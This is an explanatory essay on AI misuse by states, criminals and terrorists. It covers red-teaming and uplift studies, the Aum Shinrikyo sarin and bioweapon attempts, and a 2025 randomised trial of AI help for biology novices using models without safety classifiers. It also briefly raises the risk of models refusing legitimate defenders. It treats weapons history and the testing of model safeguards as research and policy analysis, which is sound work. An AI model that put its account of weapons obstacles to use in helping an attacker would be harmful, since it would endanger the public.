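# Bad actors and AI risk: how misuse by states and criminals shapes the case for safety work

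## The argument, its terms and the kinds of evidence

In discussions of AI safety, misuse means harm that a human user of an AI system intends, rather than harm from the system's own errors or aims. Examples range from a fraudster cloning the voice of a victim's relative to steal the victim's savings, to a spy having a model write intrusion software, to a terrorist getting help with a weapon that kills thousands. Writers on the subject use "bad actors" to mean the people, groups and governments that would deliberately use AI to do serious harm, but they disagree about who qualifies.

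Misuse is a separate problem from alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. If a model does exactly what its user wants, and the user wants to shut down a hospital, alignment with the user has made things worse. A developer can train the model to refuse such users, but this helps only while the model keeps refusing, and only against people who cannot get a similar model elsewhere. So even someone who expects alignment to go well has a reason to care about safeguards, security at AI companies and who gets the strongest models first.

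### The premises

Most versions of the argument from bad actors rest on four premises.

1. Advanced AI is dual-use: the same knowledge or skill serves both beneficial and harmful ends.
2. Its capabilities diffuse, which is to say that they spread from the developers who first have them to everyone else.
3. Some actors intend serious harm.
4. Defences take time to build, and more time to install.

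If all of these hold, there will be periods when people who want to do great harm have tools their targets are not ready for.

Dual use is the least contentious of the premises. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, the leading general-purpose systems could write and debug software, analyse scientific material and help users plan multi-step tasks, though unevenly. Finding software flaws is an example of dual use. A model that finds a zero-day, a flaw with no fix because the program's maker does not yet know of it, has done the same work whether the finding goes to the maker, who repairs the program, or to an intruder. Part of the recent gain in finding flaws comes from scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it plan, use tools and chain steps together. A model connected to tools so that it can carry out multi-step tasks is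 called an AI agent.

Diffusion has several routes. A frontier model, one of the most capable general models at a given time, starts with one developer. Rivals can build their own, steal it, or use distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some developers also publish open-weight models, which lag behind the frontier but whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. In June 2026 the heads of the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in months. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) links the warning to a fear that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea may rapidly catch up with capabilities developed in the US, but the warning does not measure how fast diffusion is happening.

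Some people almost certainly intend serious harm, but it is much less clear how many there are or whether they would use AI. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* reports that frontier developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled cyber, biological or chemical terror attack as a credible concern. This is good evidence of what developers and officials think, but we can infer little from it about what terrorists want.

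Weaknesses in defences are often old. In a statement headed *Cyber chief*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations open to AI that finds and exploits longstanding weaknesses. An organisation that has lived with a known flaw for years may not repair it as soon as attackers get better tools. This premise is about timing, so it is compatible with an offence-defence balance (whether a technology helps attackers or defenders more at equal investment) that favours the defender. *AI will elevate near term cybersecurity risks* (Galvin, 2026) reports that the US National Academies took roughly that position in June 2026, expecting more risk soon but stronger security in the long run if investment and coordination follow.

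### Three conclusions that can conflict

People who accept the premises draw different practical conclusions from them, and each conclusion needs something extra to be true.

Some conclude that AI developers should build safeguards and security. Safeguards include classifiers, which are separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests or answers, and trusted access, which limits a dangerous capability to users whose identity and purpose the developer has checked. Security means protecting the model itself from theft. These measures don't do much good if the attacker can get an equally good tool elsewhere, so the case for them is strongest when only a few developers have the capability.

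Others conclude that defenders should get AI quickly, so that they can find and fix weaknesses before attackers reach them. This works only if defenders can fix flaws about as fast as AI finds them. It can also conflict with safeguards, because a model that refuses to help an intruder look for flaws in a hospital's network may also refuse the hospital's own security staff. Trusted access is meant to resolve this conflict by giving vetted defenders capabilities that are withheld from other users.

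The remaining conclusion is that one's own country should stay ahead of rivals, so that a hostile state never has the strongest AI. This requires two large extra assumptions, that the rival would be the more dangerous holder of the technology and that the leader would use its lead for something protective. This aim can also conflict directly with the case for safeguards. Tests for dangerous capabilities take time, tight security slows down a company's own researchers, and a developer that fears a rival has a reason to cut back on both. If the leader skimps on security, the rival may steal the technology. The two aims are compatible when the lead is long enough to leave time for testing, and theorists have built formal models of races to work out when that is so.

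The same premises can also support other policies. Josh Goldstein of Georgetown University and Girish Sastry of OpenAI note in *The PPOu Framework* (2024) that AI companies have cited misuse as a reason to control access to their models more tightly, policymakers as a reason for regulation, and others as a reason to stop developing stronger models altogether. They treat all of these as reasons to examine the risk itself more strictly. Several of the parties have something to gain, since a company that sells closed models benefits from an argument against open ones, and a company in a race benefits from an argument for staying ahead. These interests do not make the arguments wrong, but they are a reason to ask what each speaker could observe.

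### Who the bad actors are

States, criminal groups, ideological groups and lone individuals differ in what they want, in what they can spend and in what holds them back.

A state typically wants secrets, military advantage, leverage over other states or control over its own population. It has by far the most money and staff, and some states can train strong models themselves. It also has a great deal to lose, because others can retaliate against its territory and its own population would catch any disease it released. It therefore has much more reason to use AI for spying than to cause an indiscriminate catastrophe.

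Criminal groups want money, which gives them reasons to limit the harm they do. Their victims must remain able to pay, and an attack that kills people or stops a country's fuel supply attracts more police attention than most gangs want. But gangs can only avoid harm they foresee, and malicious software can spread further than its author planned.

Ideological groups vary the most. Many depend on sympathisers whom a massacre would repel, but a few, especially those with apocalyptic beliefs, may have mass death as their goal. Their resources range from almost nothing to those of a medium-sized company. A lone individual has the least money and the fewest skills, but he also has nobody to talk him out of an attack and no accomplice who might give him away.

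Very roughly, the actors best able to do enormous harm have had the most reasons not to. Much of the worry about AI comes from the possibility that it weakens this link between capability and restraint, by giving a small group or a single person the expertise that used to require an institution. The categories of actor overlap, since governments hire and tolerate criminals. A list of bad actors drawn up in Washington will also differ from one drawn up in Beijing.

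### From the 2018 report to the vulnerable world

The argument took its modern form in February 2018 with *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 100-page report by 26 authors from 14 institutions, including Oxford, Cambridge, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and OpenAI, then a non-profit. The report grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford (Cussins, *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, 2018). Miles Brundage of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and his co-authors sorted the threats into digital, physical and political security. Their central argument was that AI would remove an economic trade-off attackers had always faced, between reaching many victims and tailoring the attack to one of them.

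Brundage and his co-authors looked five to ten years ahead in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They expected automated hacking, synthetic voices that impersonate real people, spam tailored with details from social media, commercial drones turned into weapons, and cheap, believable fake videos, according to the University of Cambridge's *Global AI experts sound the alarm*. Some of this has already happened. Malicious actors now clone the voices of executives and family members to get victims to transfer money, according to a summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026 by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* also discusses whether attackers or defenders would come out ahead in the long run, but its abstract says it does not settle the question. It recommends that AI researchers learn from fields with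 a longer history of handling dual-use risks, such as computer security.

In June 2026 Anadolu Agency, the Turkish state news agency, described a similar warning in a new report by the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, without giving the report's title or authors. By Anadolu's account, the researchers regard cybercrime as perhaps the most immediate risk. They ask for rigorous testing before deployment, more openness about frontier systems and closer international coordination, but not for a halt. Most of the risks they list (cyberattacks, fraud, disinformation, armed drones) were already in the 2018 report, which the same centre helped produce, so the new report is better read as a restatement than as independent confirmation. Two worries are more prominent than they were in Cambridge's 2018 announcement: AI agents that act for long stretches with little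 human oversight, and AI help with biological and chemical research.

"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, puts the argument in its most general form. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far humanity has drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His best-known example is an imagined world in which nuclear explosions need only simple, common materials and no state-sized industry. Bostrom hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent their citizens from committing crimes, the world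 cannot reliably solve its coordination problems, and human motives are so diverse that at least a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

The remedies he considers are correspondingly drastic and include preventive policing backed by surveillance of nearly everybody. The astrophysicist Martin Rees, a co-founder of the Cambridge centre, sees the same difficulty. In Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026), he points out that it is possible to detect somebody building a nuclear weapon, while a lone person in a laboratory can create a pathogen, and he worries about "how to eliminate the risk without intrusive surveillance". A government with that much surveillance could itself be a bad actor.

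Bostrom's hypothesis is conditional and is not evidence that AI is a black ball or will produce one. It adds to the 2018 report the point that even very rare malice is enough to cause a catastrophe if the technology gives enough people the means.

### How many attackers to expect

A small calculation shows how this works. All the numbers in it are invented. Suppose that 30,000 people have the skill to cause some great harm in the next ten years, and that one person in a million is willing to. Write *N* for the number of people who are able and *p* for the share of them who are willing. The expected number of attackers is

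*N* × *p* = 30,000 × 0.000001 = 0.03.

Now suppose AI makes 3 million people able to attack and changes nothing else, including how malicious anyone is. The expected number of attackers becomes 3. If attackers arise independently, the chance of at least one, 1 − e^(−*Np*), rises from about 3 per cent to about 95 per cent.

The calculation assumes that ability and intent are independent, so that capable people are just as likely to be willing as anyone else. There are reasons to doubt this, some suggesting that capable people are more likely to be willing and others that they are less likely.

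Expertise may restrain people. Someone who has spent ten years learning biology has a career, colleagues who would notice, and perhaps a past background check. If one in ten million of the 30,000 present experts is willing to attack, and one in a million of the 2,970,000 newcomers, the experts contribute 0.003 expected attackers and the newcomers 2.97. AI then multiplies the expected number of attackers by about a thousand, compared with a hundred in the simple version.

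Alternatively, intent may drive people to acquire the skill, in which case the most determined are already among the experts. If one in 10,000 present experts is willing to attack, but only one in ten million newcomers is, the expected number of attackers rises from 3 before AI to about 3.3 after it, an increase of a tenth. However, these assumptions imply that several skilled people should attempt something terrible every decade, so a historical record with few such attempts would be evidence against these assumptions. It would be weaker evidence against a milder version of the same idea.

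First, willingness may depend on effort. A person with a grievance who would never study for years might still spend a weekend learning, in which case AI raises *p* as well as *N*. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors without fundamentally changing their goals, but that judgement concerns people who are already hostile. Second, not every attempt succeeds. Suppose that, in the simple case, the experts always succeed and the newcomers, who have a model's advice but no hands-on practice, succeed one time in a hundred. The newcomers then add about 0.03 expected successes to the experts' 0.03, so AI only doubles the danger.

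The argument is valid in outline, but the same rise in the number of people able to cause harm can increase the danger by a tenth or multiply it by a thousand, depending on facts about people that nobody has measured well.

### What each kind of evidence can show

The empirical work repeatedly uses two quantities, uplift and marginal risk. Uplift is how much more an actor can do with AI than with the other tools available. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond that from existing tools and information. A model that outputs a dangerous recipe provides little uplift if an ordinary web search turns up the same recipe.

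Goldstein and Sastry propose ordering the evidence by plausibility, performance and observed use, a framework they call PPOu. For a particular AI system and a particular malicious use, an analyst asks whether the system can be used that way at all, how well it performs, and whether anyone uses it that way in practice.

Capability tests mostly address plausibility. The usual method is red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to get the dangerous behaviour out of the model. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it tested more than 30 frontier systems over two years, in domains including cyber, chemistry and biology. Such tests have the great advantage that they can happen before release. But when a model fails, the testers cannot be sure whether it lacks the ability or whether they asked in the wrong way, which Goldstein and Sastry call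 the capability elicitation problem. A better prompt, an added tool or permission to retry can turn the failure into a success. Goldstein and Sastry therefore suggest a safety margin, under which testers count a use as plausible if the model comes close enough that later improvements might close the gap. Who does the testing also matters. A company's own staff know the system best, but they may play down risks if they believe the company wants to release it, and outside testers often have to sign non-disclosure agreements.

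Performance research examines whether a model is useful to a criminal, which takes much more than doing something once. Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions, are cheap and easy to repeat, but the answers may have been in a model's training data, and an exam tests only part of the work. Experiments are closer to real use. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators, some written by humans and some by an AI model. The legislators answered the AI letters only a few per cent less often, which suggests that mass letters from fake constituents could work. In a controlled trial of uplift, researchers randomly assign people to use either a model or only the usual tools, then compare how far each group gets.

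A striking demonstration can mislead if it doesn't compare chatbots with existing tools. In 2023 students at MIT got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens, and the exercise drew attention from policymakers and the press. As Goldstein and Sastry point out, the exercise did not test whether the chatbots did better than Google, and follow-up studies that measured uplift gave less clear results. Even a good trial has unavoidable limits. The participants are volunteers without malice, the researchers cannot let them finish a weapon, and the model may be obsolete by the time the results come out.

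Observed use is the only direct evidence of what bad actors choose to do, and their choices have surprised analysts before. In the 1980s, US officials feared that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks. The problem that developed instead was criminals using encryption to hide from the police. For any observed case, Goldstein and Sastry recommend asking what exactly the user did with the AI, who the user was, and how often such use occurs. The answers help distinguish one person who asks about a chemical weapon once from dozens of groups who keep returning with practical follow-up questions.

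Historical cases from before modern AI are partial evidence. They show real intent and where attackers got stuck, which helps in judging whether AI would have helped them, but they cannot prove that it would have. They are also few, and the plots the public knows about may differ from those nobody discovered.

For AI itself, the main source is the threat report, in which a company describes users it has caught and banned. Only the company can see the prompts and answers, but it usually loses sight of the operation once the user leaves its service. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) acknowledges that threat actors combine AI with websites, social media accounts and other ordinary tools, and may use different models at different points in one operation. Threat reports also omit users who avoid detection, and if those users differ from the ones who are caught, collecting more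 reports will not correct the bias. Goldstein and Sastry observed in 2024 that no third party verified whether companies would catch particular kinds of misuse. Companies also benefit from publishing these reports, since describing a foiled attack advertises both their vigilance and the power of their product.

Researchers can't observe harms that have never happened, so to judge the risk they have to model the steps an attacker would need or ask experts. For example, Matthew van der Merwe, in work listed on GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page, defines a catastrophic cyberattack on the US power grid as one that blacks out around 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times more disruption than any cyberattack on a grid has caused.

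*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a large Delphi study, in which experts give estimates and then revise them after considering one another's reasoning. Its 272 participants put the chance of catastrophic harm from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks between 2025 and 2030 at 21.0 per cent on average, with a confidence interval from 15.1 to 27.5, assuming nobody adds further protections specific to AI. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, as Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) explains, so a single very expensive cyberattack would qualify. The interval expresses only the uncertainty about the experts' average. Individual estimates can lie much further apart, and even a precisely known average can be wrong.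 Goldstein and Sastry cite a review of 400 long-term forecasts in which most of the underlying papers had a success rate below one half, and they also mention expert forecasts that greatly underestimated AI progress.

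## Aum Shinrikyo: a rich group that tried to make weapons of mass destruction

Aum Shinrikyo was a Japanese religious movement that tried to make biological and chemical weapons in the early 1990s and released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway in March 1995. Its leaders wanted to kill large numbers of people and had plenty of money and access to trained scientists. The difficulties they had give some idea of what such a group lacks and whether an AI model could supply it.

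The most detailed evidence comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2011), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led a team that interviewed and wrote to former leaders of the cult, some of them on death row. Philipp Bleek, a nonproliferation scholar who worked on the early stages of the study, notes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that nobody appears to have questioned them closely about the biological programme before. The Japanese authorities cared more about the chemical weapons, which had killed people. Much of the biological story therefore rests on what convicted men remembered many years later. Danzig had long called for stronger defences against bioterrorism, but the finding that the biological programme failed badly does little to support his cause, which is a reason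 to trust it.

### Money, members and motive

Shoko Asahara founded the group as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan. The cult claimed another 30,000 to 50,000 in Russia, according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Staff Statement* (1995), though the Japanese government had not publicly confirmed those figures. Only about a dozen people in Asahara's inner circle carried out the killings and attacks. Ordinary members helped staff the weapons sites, often without knowing what they were for.

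The cult was worth about $1.5 billion in March 1995, by one estimate. It owned about two dozen properties in Japan and, by Bleek's account, spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. Some of this spending was unwise. The cult bought land in Australia, hoping to mine uranium, and several members visited the inventor Nikola Tesla's archive in Serbia to look for plans for a machine that causes earthquakes. The cult was good at recruiting scientists and engineers, but most were young and inexperienced.

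Asahara's beliefs became more dangerous in stages. He first taught that he and his followers could avert a coming apocalypse, then that only they would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. The last change seems to have followed the 1990 parliamentary elections, in which the cult spent millions of dollars and won almost no votes. By then its leaders had killed a member who wanted to leave, a lawyer for members' families, and the lawyer's wife and one-year-old son. Bleek thinks these crimes made mass murder easier to contemplate. They also made it hard for anyone in the inner circle to back out, since all of them were implicated.

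### The biological programme

The cult made serious attempts with two biological agents: botulinum toxin, a poison that certain bacteria produce, and the bacterium that causes anthrax.

The group began work on the toxin in 1990. Danzig and colleagues estimate that it produced about 450 metric tons of liquid. Members tested the liquid on mice, and it had no effect. One member fell into a tank of it and nearly drowned, but showed no sign of illness afterwards. The leaders still had it sprayed from trucks near two US naval bases, Narita airport, the Japanese parliament and the Imperial Palace. Nobody fell ill, and the police did not notice.

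In 1992 the cult turned to anthrax. It had a strain used for vaccines, and two of the members Danzig's team interviewed said the group knew this and planned to make the strain lethal by genetic engineering. Bleek considers such engineering almost certainly beyond their ability. In 1993 the cult sprayed the material from the roof of a building in a residential neighbourhood. Neighbours complained about the smell and the police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack. As far as anyone knows, the anthrax programme harmed no one.

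Bleek calls this failure overdetermined, meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. The cult probably never had a dangerous organism. If it had, its members would probably have struggled to grow it, would almost certainly have exposed themselves to it, and would have spread it too badly to make many other people ill. Asahara instead decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

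### Sarin in Matsumoto and Tokyo

The chemical programme partly succeeded. According to CNAS's account of the report's launch, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Danzig said that growing bacteria requires "a hands-on feel", whereas someone with suitable training can make a chemical agent by following instructions. The cult's lead biologist, Seiichi Endo, had trained as a virologist and had little experience with bacteria.

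The cult built a plant meant to produce thousands of kilograms of sarin a year. In the autumn of 1994 it tried to recruit Russian chemical weapons engineers to get the plant working, but failed. In the second edition of their report, Danzig and colleagues conclude that the cult made sizeable quantities of sarin in the laboratory but never produced it in the factory.

On 27 June 1994, members released sarin from a converted truck in a residential part of Matsumoto, hoping to kill judges who were hearing a case against the cult. Eight people died, one of them in 2008, and more than 500 others were injured. Nine months later, expecting a police raid, the leaders brought forward an attack on the Tokyo subway. Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* gives 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured, while Fox News' *Study* gives more than 6,000 injured.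 Some later counts put the deaths at 14.

The journal article *Chemical/Biological Terrorism* (1996) argues that the attack could have caused tens of thousands of casualties if the sarin had been purer and spread by a less crude method. "Casualties" normally includes the injured, so the actual total was closer to this figure than the death toll suggests. Still, the cult killed about 20 people in two attacks, after years of work and with a budget that most terrorist groups could not match.

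### Which obstacles better advice could remove

How to sort the cult's obstacles is a matter of judgement, and it depends heavily on the idea of tacit knowledge, which is skill that people learn through practice and cannot fully put into words. A cook who can tell by touch when dough is ready has it, and so does a microbiologist who can see that a culture has gone wrong.

Of the cult's obstacles, isolation is the one that advice could most plausibly have removed. Danzig and colleagues found that the cult had little trouble getting information, but that secrecy kept its few trusted scientists from asking outsiders for a second opinion when something failed. A capable AI model could have provided expert advice without the cult having to recruit an outsider or trust one with its plans. However, the company running the model might have read the questions, a risk that books don't carry. The model's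 answers might also have shown the leaders early on which projects were hopeless.

Hands-on skill is harder to classify. A model cannot practise for someone, but it may be able to shorten the practice by explaining what went wrong. A laboratory trial in 2025 tried to measure how much this helps beginners. Delivery is also hard to classify. The cult's first pump for spreading anthrax "spouted like a whale", in one member's words, and shifting winds spoiled other attempts. Advice might help with planning, but somebody still has to build the equipment and test it without attracting attention.

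Other obstacles had little to do with knowledge. Advice alone could not supply a dangerous organism, and the cult avoided legitimate suppliers because it feared that investigators would trace a purchase. The police also delayed the cult considerably, even though Danzig's team describes their pursuit of it as "remarkably lax". When officers arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in 1990, the others expected a raid and dismantled their chemical and biological facilities, which the police did not know existed.

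The way the cult was run also hindered its weapons work. Rank counted for more than skill, and senior members exaggerated their projects' progress to please Asahara, who could start or stop a programme on a whim. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) suggests that cult-like organisations may be the least suited to this work, because a paranoid atmosphere full of fantasy is bad for scientific judgement. This may be some comfort, since the beliefs that make a group want mass death can also make it bad at science, but it is a tendency at most. Devotion also kept Aum's members working through years of failure that would have discouraged ordinary criminals.

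### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. During the programme's main modern phase, from the early 1970s to the early 1990s, the Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people on it, in secret and in breach of a treaty it had signed. Aum had perhaps a dozen people it trusted completely, and its weapons work lasted about five years, with long interruptions.

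A biological attack need not take tens of thousands of people. The Soviet military wanted large stocks of many agents for use in a war, and a terrorist group could settle for much less. Danzig and colleagues point out that states have more staff and can consult outside experts more easily than terrorist groups can. A state can also keep specialists on one problem for years and protect them from the police. AI might give a small group some of the advice that a large staff provides, but it would not give the group more people it can trust in a laboratory, or more time before somebody notices. Security Debrief's opinion piece *A Retrospective Look at Chem-Bio Terrorism* (2011) argues that a less erratic group could have done far more damage than Aum, though nothing comparable to the Soviet programme.

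### Two readings of the failure

Some people find Aum's case reassuring because it shows that wanting to kill thousands and having the money to try are not enough. Rosenau concluded in 2001 that a deadly biological attack may be far harder than many had claimed. Others are alarmed because, in their view, Aum lacked only expertise, which AI may soon offer to anyone.

The reassuring reading fits the biological programme well but the chemical one badly. The cult made many blunders, but by trial and error it produced sarin that killed people. The CNAS report, as quoted by Fox News, warns that "Aum found paths to WMD, and other terrorists are likely to do the same". If the police had left the cult alone for another year or two, the factory might have worked.

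The alarming reading also has some support. The cult did better where written instructions were more useful, and its attempt to hire Russian engineers suggests that its leaders knew they lacked expertise. But its scientists already had plenty of information, so an AI that only made facts easier to find would have added little. The leaders also sprayed the liquid even though it hadn't harmed the mice in their own experiment, so they probably wouldn't have listened to a chatbot either. A better-run group would listen, though, so AI may be most useful to groups unlike Aum.

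Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack requires four things (a dangerous agent, the skill to produce it, a way to spread it, and enough time before the police arrive) and that a group has a one in five chance of managing each. Its chance of managing all four is 1 in 625. If AI raises the chance to one in two for skill and for delivery, the overall chance becomes 1 in 100. The group is then about six times as likely to succeed, but it will still almost certainly fail. This calculation assumes that the four steps are independent. In Aum's case they were not, because secrecy and bad management made several of them harder at once. A group without those faults would find several steps easier at once, so its chances would be better than this calculation suggests.

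### One famous case

Aum shows that a wealthy group that employs scientists can want mass death and spend years working on weapons of mass destruction in a rich democracy before the police stop it. We can't infer from one case how often this happens, or what usually stops such groups, since people study Aum because it got further than others.

The case has misled people before. According to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019), several senior public figures and political scientists predicted after the Tokyo attack that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. No such attack came in the next ten years. Ian Reader, a scholar of Japan, writes that Aum shaped American counterterrorism policy before September 2001, and that specialists now debate whether this led the United States to underestimate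 more conventional attacks.

Groups like Aum seem to be very rare, though a few others, including al-Qaeda and the Tamil Tigers of Sri Lanka, have made some effort to get weapons of mass destruction. Bleek, writing in or after 2011, counts only two known attempts outside governments to make and spread anthrax or any airborne biological weapon: Aum's and the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people in the United States. The FBI concluded that a US Army biodefence scientist, Bruce Ivins, had sent the letters, though he died before any trial. If the FBI was right, one man with decades of hands-on experience carried out the more successful of the two attempts. That would fit the view that skill is the main barrier, and would count against the hope that experts are too restrained to attack.

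How much this record should reassure us depends on why it is so short. One participant in *Malicious non-state actors and AI safety*, an online forum discussion, argues that people who wanted to cause as much suffering as possible would already have more effective means than a mass shooting, and that such people hardly exist, since we do not see those means used. The original poster replies that in a world of eight billion, one such person may be enough. Neither offers data. The record is evidence that few people have been both able and willing to carry out such attacks, but it does not show whether ability or willingness was lacking. Danzig compared the world's dealings with bizarre cults to Russian roulette, in which most of the chambers are empty. Counting past attacks also leaves out anyone who wanted to do what Aum did but never started because it looked too difficult, and AI would be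 most likely to change the behaviour of those people.

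## The 2025 laboratory trial of AI help for novices in biology

In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research nonprofit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, tested whether AI models help beginners with practical biology. Aum's scientists had lacked hands-on skill, and the cult's history can't tell us whether better advice would have made up for that. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the results of what they describe as the largest public randomised trial of the question. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI behind chatbots.)

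### How the trial worked

The team recruited 153 people from the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates in science or engineering, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet, but the team blocked every AI tool it knew of. The other 77 could use the internet and the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These models ran without their usual safety classifiers.

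For eight weeks the participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 sessions of four hours. Staff gave them safety training and a short statement of each goal, but no instructions, and the participants had to work out which materials to ask for. The five tasks imitated reverse genetics, the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Three tasks formed the core of the trial: keeping human cells alive over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that cannot replicate by itself. The other two were pipetting (measuring out tiny volumes of liquid) and measuring RNA.

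The people who scored the samples did not know which group each sample came from, and the team registered its main test in advance. These precautions matter because several of those involved had a stake in the result. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies set up, paid for part of the trial, and staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped design and run it. AI companies benefit if their models are found to be harmless. Sentinel Bio, another funder, works on biosecurity and has some stake in the threat being real.

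### The main result

The primary endpoint, the main measure a team chooses in advance, was completion of all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). If AI made no difference, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to AI about three times in four.

The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks, as the success rates in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* show:

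| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The clearest difference was in keeping cells alive, where the AI group succeeded more often and about six days sooner. Among all participants, the difference in success rates just missed the usual standard of statistical significance (P = 0.059). It met the standard among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, where the rates were 80 per cent with AI and 63 per cent without (P = 0.025). However, Hong and colleagues tested four tasks in this way without correcting for the number of tests. If AI had no real effect on any task, four independent tests would still have about a 19 per cent chance of producing at least one significant result.

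### What nine completions can show

Nine people finished the core tasks, far fewer than the team had expected. It had predicted that 18.8 per cent of the internet group and 40.4 per cent of the AI group would finish, a gap that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect.

The internet group had five completions, so the AI group would have needed 13 for the difference to be statistically significant under the team's test. That is 17 per cent of the AI group, or more than two and a half times the internet group's rate. Two more completions would have put the AI group ahead. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of finishing, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

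Because so few people had finished, the researchers then decided to fit a statistical model to all five tasks at once, allowing for differences in how hard the tasks were and how able the participants were. The model estimates that AI multiplies a novice's success rate on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 (a reduction of about a quarter) to 2.62. It gives a probability of 85.5 per cent that AI helps at all.

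So 1.4 is a reasonable best guess, but the result is also consistent with AI doubling a beginner's chances or not helping at all. The interval does make a fivefold or tenfold effect on the average beginner unlikely, at least with the models of mid-2025.

The 1.4 is the estimated effect on a single task, not on building a whole virus. If AI multiplied the success rate by 1.4 on each of three independent tasks, the chance of completing all three would be multiplied by 1.4³, or about 2.7. The model's estimate for the three core tasks together was only 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35. It was presumably lower because the AI group did no better at assembling DNA, and because the tasks were not independent (a careful person tends to do well at all of them).

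Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps and found that, for 21 of them, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the other group. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so a few good participants can raise the numbers at every step of a task. Still, it suggests that AI helped people get started, which would matter more to someone with years to spend than to someone with eight weeks.

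### Why beginners got so little from the models

The AI group used the models heavily, at about 23 prompts per person per day, but both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that video demonstrations may convey tacit knowledge better than text.

The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells. They did worse on DNA assembly, often giving wrong sequences and recommending the wrong materials. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested the right ones at similar rates. An experienced biologist might have noticed the models' errors, but a beginner has no way to. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models were helping, while the internet group became more convinced that the models would have helped.

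The participants may have used the models badly. Two in five never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have been useful. Participants who used the models more did no better at keeping cells alive, but this is weak evidence against poor use as an explanation, since people who are stuck probably ask more questions.

The trial was in some ways easier than a real attempt to make a weapon, because the team supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified the DNA task, and let participants do the tasks separately instead of as one project. It was harder in other ways, because participants had 156 hours in all, could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and worked for hourly pay and a bonus.

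The average result is also a limited guide to what an attacker could do. Five people with hardly any training completed all three core tasks in eight weeks using only the internet. The tasks were simplified and the virus was harmless, but this is some evidence that a small share of beginners can learn the basic skills without AI. An unusually able and determined person may also get much more out of a model than the typical student did.

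### Written plans and tests on a screen

Most earlier studies had asked people to write plans. In 2024, researchers at the RAND Corporation compared plans for a biological attack made with and without a chatbot and found no significant difference. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students that year, and access to GPT-4 raised their scores slightly but not significantly. In 2025, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon, some of them with a version of Claude that had no safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). Physical experiments before the Active Site trial had been very small, such as a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory with ten participants.

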